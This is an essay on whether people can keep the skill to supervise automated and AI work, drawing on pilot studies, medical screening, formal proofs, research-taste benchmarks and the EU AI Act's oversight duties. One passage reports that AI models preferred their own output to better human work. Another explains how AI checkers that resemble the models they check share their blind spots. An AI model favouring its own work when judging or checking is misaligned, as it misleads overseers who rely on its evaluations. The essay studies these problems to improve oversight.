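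The researchers also secretly disabled the warnings and made instruments fail. When a heading indicator went wrong, 15 pilots said something was odd, but only 10 compared it with the other instruments and 9 identified the fault. When an altimeter lagged, 12 of the 16 pilots strayed more than 300 feet from their assigned altitude. Pilots who said they had practiced diagnosing such failures in their airline's training did no better than the others.

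The pilots' manual skills held up better than their ability to follow the flight and diagnose a fault, which are the skills closest to supervision. That should worry anyone who expects a tool to take over the handwork and leave judgment intact. Most of the pilots could still tell that something was wrong, like a colleague who feels that a poster is off but can't say why.

Casner and colleagues think pilots' skills depend on whether they follow along while the computer works. The researchers asked pilots every few minutes what they were thinking about, and those whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors. But this is a correlation among 16 people, some of whom may always have been both less attentive and worse at navigating. Nobody had tested them earlier in their careers or compared them with pilots who fly without automation, so the study can't show how much skill they had lost.

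Manual skills need practice too. A safety paper from ICAO, the United Nations aviation agency, cites research by Haslbeck and Hoermann in which long-haul first officers had more difficulty flying by hand than their short-haul colleagues. Daily practice seemed to matter more than total hours. All the pilots Casner studied had also learned to fly by hand before they relied on automation. Bainbridge thought later generations would lack that experience.

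American airlines have to train pilots to fly certain maneuvers by hand, including recovery from a stall and flight with unreliable airspeed readings. The FAA, the US aviation regulator, also recommends in its nonbinding guidance *Flightpath Management* (2022) that airlines encourage pilots to fly by hand on ordinary flights when conditions allow, sometimes for an entire departure or arrival. It advises against quotas such as ten hours a month unless scientific evidence supports them. It also recommends surprise exercises, because pilots know the standard ones so well that passing them may reveal little about their skill.

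European advice is more cautious. EASA's *Manual Flight Training and Operations* (2025) also encourages manual practice, but recommends that airlines carefully assess when pilots may do it with passengers aboard. Some European airlines require full automation except at takeoff and landing, while others encourage pilots to disconnect it whenever they can.

The people who most need practice may get the least. Halldale's *Global Survey Reveals Manual Flight Skills Crisis* (2025) reports a small survey of airline training managers and chief pilots. Some of them said that less experienced pilots fly by hand less often than experienced ones. Some pilots also avoid hand-flying because the airline's monitoring system might flag an untidy landing approach. A studio that tracked every layout a junior had to redo could discourage practice in the same way.

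### When checking is easier than making

All this would matter much less if checking took less skill than making, as it sometimes does. Most people need a while to find two whole numbers above 1 that multiply to 8,051, but they can confirm that 83 × 97 = 8,051 with one multiplication. For problems like this, a weak supervisor can safely check a far stronger worker.

The best recent example comes from mathematics. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He had found it with the company's AI, Claude (Understanding AI, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, 2026). The proof ran to 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a program checks that each step follows from the ones before. A person reading one line a second, day and night, would have needed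 more than six months to read it. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the day after its release, following several independent checks that nobody had to be as good at mathematics as Claude to run (*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026).

People must still confirm that the theorem in the file is the one they meant. The hypothesis is that the zeta function equals zero only at the known points −2, −4, −6 and so on, and at points on one particular line. If the file had defined the function wrongly, or included an assumption that could never be true, the program would have accepted a correct proof of something else. The statement is far shorter than the proof, but checking it takes someone who knows both number theory and Lean. The program also can't identify which of the proof's ideas are worth teaching.

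Most work gives a supervisor only part of this advantage, because confirming a fault is easier than confirming that there are none, which can take nearly as much skill as doing the work. If detection software draws a box around a growth, the doctor can remove it and a laboratory can establish whether it was an adenoma, but if the software draws no box, the doctor has to search the whole bowel to find out whether the software missed anything. Similarly, the art director can check a suspicious date against the contract in seconds, but to approve a poster she has to think of everything that might be wrong with it.

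People may also fail to recognize the right answer when it is on the screen. Sánchez describes a randomized trial in which physicians reasoned through written cases. Those with access to GPT-4 scored 76 percent and those without it 74 percent, while GPT-4 alone scored 92 percent. Perhaps the physicians should have left these cases to GPT-4, but the researchers had a scoring key, whereas on a hospital ward nobody knows in advance which of the AI's answers are wrong.

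### Choosing between research proposals

Much research has no formal test available when someone has to decide what to do. A laboratory choosing between two proposals can't run a program to find out which is better, and it will often carry out only one.

In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested whether AI models could make such choices, using 92 pairs of AI safety research proposals. The best model agreed with the experts 60 percent of the time, compared with an estimated 77 percent for humans. Tossing a coin for each of the 92 pairs would score between about 40 and 60 percent in 19 tests out of 20, so the best model was barely distinguishable from guessing. Sarah Wang repeated the test in November with newer models, in *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE* (2026). Two scored near chance and one below it, so the newer models had apparently not improved.

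But the experts' choices are an unreliable standard. If people agree with them only about 77 percent of the time, many of the pairs are probably close or controversial, and the lack of a known correct answer is as much a problem here as it was with imitations of novelists. *How to Build a Benchmark That Actually Measures Taste* (2026) proposes settling such comparisons by a majority vote of expert raters, which makes the standard more stable but doesn't make it correct.

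*TasteVal* (2026) avoids part of the problem by having experts do the research tasks themselves. It recruited 24 people with directly relevant experience and paid them to study the field for 4 to 16 hours beforehand. At least two experts attempted each task, and the best attempt became the standard for AI systems to match. An AI model wrote the code, but the experts had to design the experiments and interpret the results without AI help. This method is closer to Berg's circus study, which compared forecasts with real audiences, than to asking a panel for its opinion. However, it works only for research that people can finish and score within a fixed budget, and many important proposals would take years.

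For *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026), the research group Epoch AI graded six recent models by hand on tasks from its own work. It reports that none met the standard it expects of its employees on any task. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and had trouble picking out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better human work. Hand grading put OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra 17 points behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of standard benchmarks.

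So people who knew the work saw a difference that the benchmarks did not show. Epoch set its own standard, and its staff may favor work done the way they would do it, just as graduates of similar writing programs may favor writing like their own. But most researchers, whatever their style, would fault a model for reusing ideas and skipping the main finding.

### AI systems that check other AI systems

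If competent people are scarce, an obvious remedy is to have AI do the checking, which already works well in some fields. Sánchez describes a Swedish trial of about 106,000 women in which radiologists read breast scans either with AI support or by the standard method of two readers per scan. With AI support, radiologists found 6.4 cancers per thousand women instead of 5.0, and their reading workload was 44 percent lower. They also caught a larger share of all the cancers found before the next screening, without more false alarms.

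In breast screening, unlike in most creative work, people can measure what a checker misses, because biopsies and later illness reveal which scans contained cancer. The screening software also did not produce the scans it checks, whereas a language model that reviews another model's essay may have learned the same habits as that model from much the same text.

A checker that resembles the maker can be nearly useless even if it is very good. Suppose a model's first draft of a long report contains 100 faults. The model rereads the draft, recognizes 80 of them and fixes those. The other 20 remain because the model does not recognize them. A second copy would find few of the 20, although it might find 80 percent of the faults in a draft by a person. An editor who recognizes only half of all faults, but whose blind spots have nothing to do with the model's, would find about ten. In general:

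faults that remain = faults in the draft × share the maker misses × share of those that the checker also misses

The last share is close to 1 for an identical copy and 0.5 for this editor. These numbers are invented, and real models sometimes catch errors on a second reading that they missed on the first. Using a different company's model should also help, to the extent that its errors differ. But there is evidence of shared blind spots. The models in Epoch's study preferred their own work, and the automatic measures of literary translation favored the versions that readers liked less.

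Someone also has to find out how much an AI checker misses. The cheapest way is for a person to inspect a random sample of the items it has passed. If 2 percent of those items are faulty, a sample of 100 will contain at least one faulty item 87 percent of the time. An inspector who recognizes only half of such faults would find at least one in 63 percent of samples. A larger sample won't help her find a kind of fault she can't recognize. AI checkers can therefore reduce the number of people a company needs for checking, but those who remain have to be at least as good as before.

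### What European law asks of overseers

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of systems it classes as high-risk. These include software that screens job applicants, grades students or assesses creditworthiness, and AI in many medical devices.

Article 14 is mainly about design. It requires developers to build high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Overseers must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, notice when it malfunctions, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, which the article names. If a system identifies people remotely from their faces or other physical features, two competent people generally have to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it. Article 26 requires organizations that use high-risk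 systems to assign oversight to people with the "necessary competence, training and authority".

The Act originally set August 2, 2026 as the starting date for these duties. The digital omnibus, a package of amendments that the European Commission proposed in November 2025, moves the date to December 2, 2027 for systems the Act lists by use, such as hiring software, and to August 2, 2028 for AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices. An employer that uses hiring software therefore has about a year to find overseers, which is enough time to run a course but not to give a beginner a recruiter's experience.

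A legal duty to appoint competent overseers could still help to produce them. A studio or bank that checks carefully is at a disadvantage if its rivals don't, and a law that binds them all removes some of that disadvantage. The law also gives employers a reason to fund checking beyond what a mistake would cost them. If enough firms need overseers, other companies can make a business of training them.

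But the Act doesn't say how to measure competence. Where experienced people are scarce, the cheapest way to comply is to appoint an overseer who attends a course and then approves nearly everything. Breaches can bring fines of up to €15 million or 3 percent of a company's worldwide turnover, but an inspector who finds a named overseer and a training certificate may have trouble proving a breach. Awareness of automation bias also offers little protection. Sánchez cites a trial in which physicians trained in AI were still misled by a model's wrong advice.

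American aviation deals with this problem by requiring airline pilots to fly specified maneuvers by hand in regular checks, so their authority rests partly on an unassisted test. Regulators could similarly have recruiters assess, without AI, a set of applications, some of which contain planted problems. The test would show how many good recruiters there are, though it would not create more by December 2027. A government could then decide whether to limit the use of the software or openly accept weaker oversight.

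The power to reject an output can also give a person little control over the result. Cao (2026) argues in *What Makes Creation Human?* that a person who writes many prompts and makes the final selection may still be working within the possibilities the system provided. For a work to count as that person's own, their reasons must shape how it develops, and they must be able to reject the system's default direction. Cao is writing about authorship, but the point applies to hiring. A recruiter who sees only an AI's shortlist can reject every name on it without learning about a better applicant the software left out.

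Article 14 won't usually apply to the art director, because a poster generator is not a high-risk system. Under a different part of the Act, publishers must disclose that a text on a matter of public interest is AI-generated, unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. The Act sets no standard for the reviewer's skill, so a newspaper that wants to avoid the label has a reason to pay for a review, but not necessarily a careful one.

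### What carries over and what does not

How far the creative case applies to another field depends largely on whether people eventually find out that a supervisor was wrong:

| Work | What shows that the supervisor was wrong | When |
|---|---|---|
| Formal proof | A program, once people agree on the statement | Almost at once |
| Flying | The aircraft's position, speed and altitude | Within minutes |
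| Colonoscopy | A cancer that appears after a clear examination | Perhaps years later |
| Hiring | The performance of those hired, but not of those rejected | Months later, or never |
| Research proposals | Results, if anyone carries out both proposals | Years later, or never |
| Concert poster | The contract, for the date; the audience's response, for part of the rest | By the night of the concert, or never |

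In the lower rows of the table, supervisors get little of the feedback that keeps judgment accurate, and a decline in their judgment could go unnoticed for a long time. Creative work is a useful guide to these cases but a poor one to formal proofs, where a program can replace most of the checker's skill.

In all these fields, the people who now supervise machines mostly learned to do the work without them, so their performance is weak evidence of how their successors will do. Other fields also have habits similar to trying first, or proposals for them. Airline crews are supposed to make their own rough calculation of where to begin a descent when the flight computer produces one. Sánchez proposes that doctors form their own hypotheses before they consult an AI, though nobody has shown that this works better. In *The AI Deskilling Paradox*, published in Communications of the ACM, Crowston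 suggests that everyone should keep certain core abilities, such as verifying a calculation and writing clearly.

Other features of creative work don't transfer to other fields. A publisher can reasonably let readers decide which of two passages is better, but whether a growth is an adenoma doesn't depend on patients' opinions. Aviation has simulators, licenses and regular checks, which a design studio would have to invent.

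Fields also differ in how much they value uniformity. Airlines want every crew to fly an approach in much the same way, and a hospital wants two doctors to find the same adenomas. In fiction and design, growing similarity between works is itself a fault. Research is closer to fiction in this respect. If a model keeps proposing variations on existing ideas, each proposal may be sensible, but a laboratory that approves them one by one could end up with a narrow research program that nobody chose.

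Research may be the next field in which AI does the making and people do the judging. In *TasteVal*'s experiments, the AI wrote the code while experts decided what to test and what the results meant, much as an art director leaves the drawing to an image generator. The experts had recently worked at places such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford, and most of them presumably learned which experiments are worth running by coding and running many bad ones themselves.
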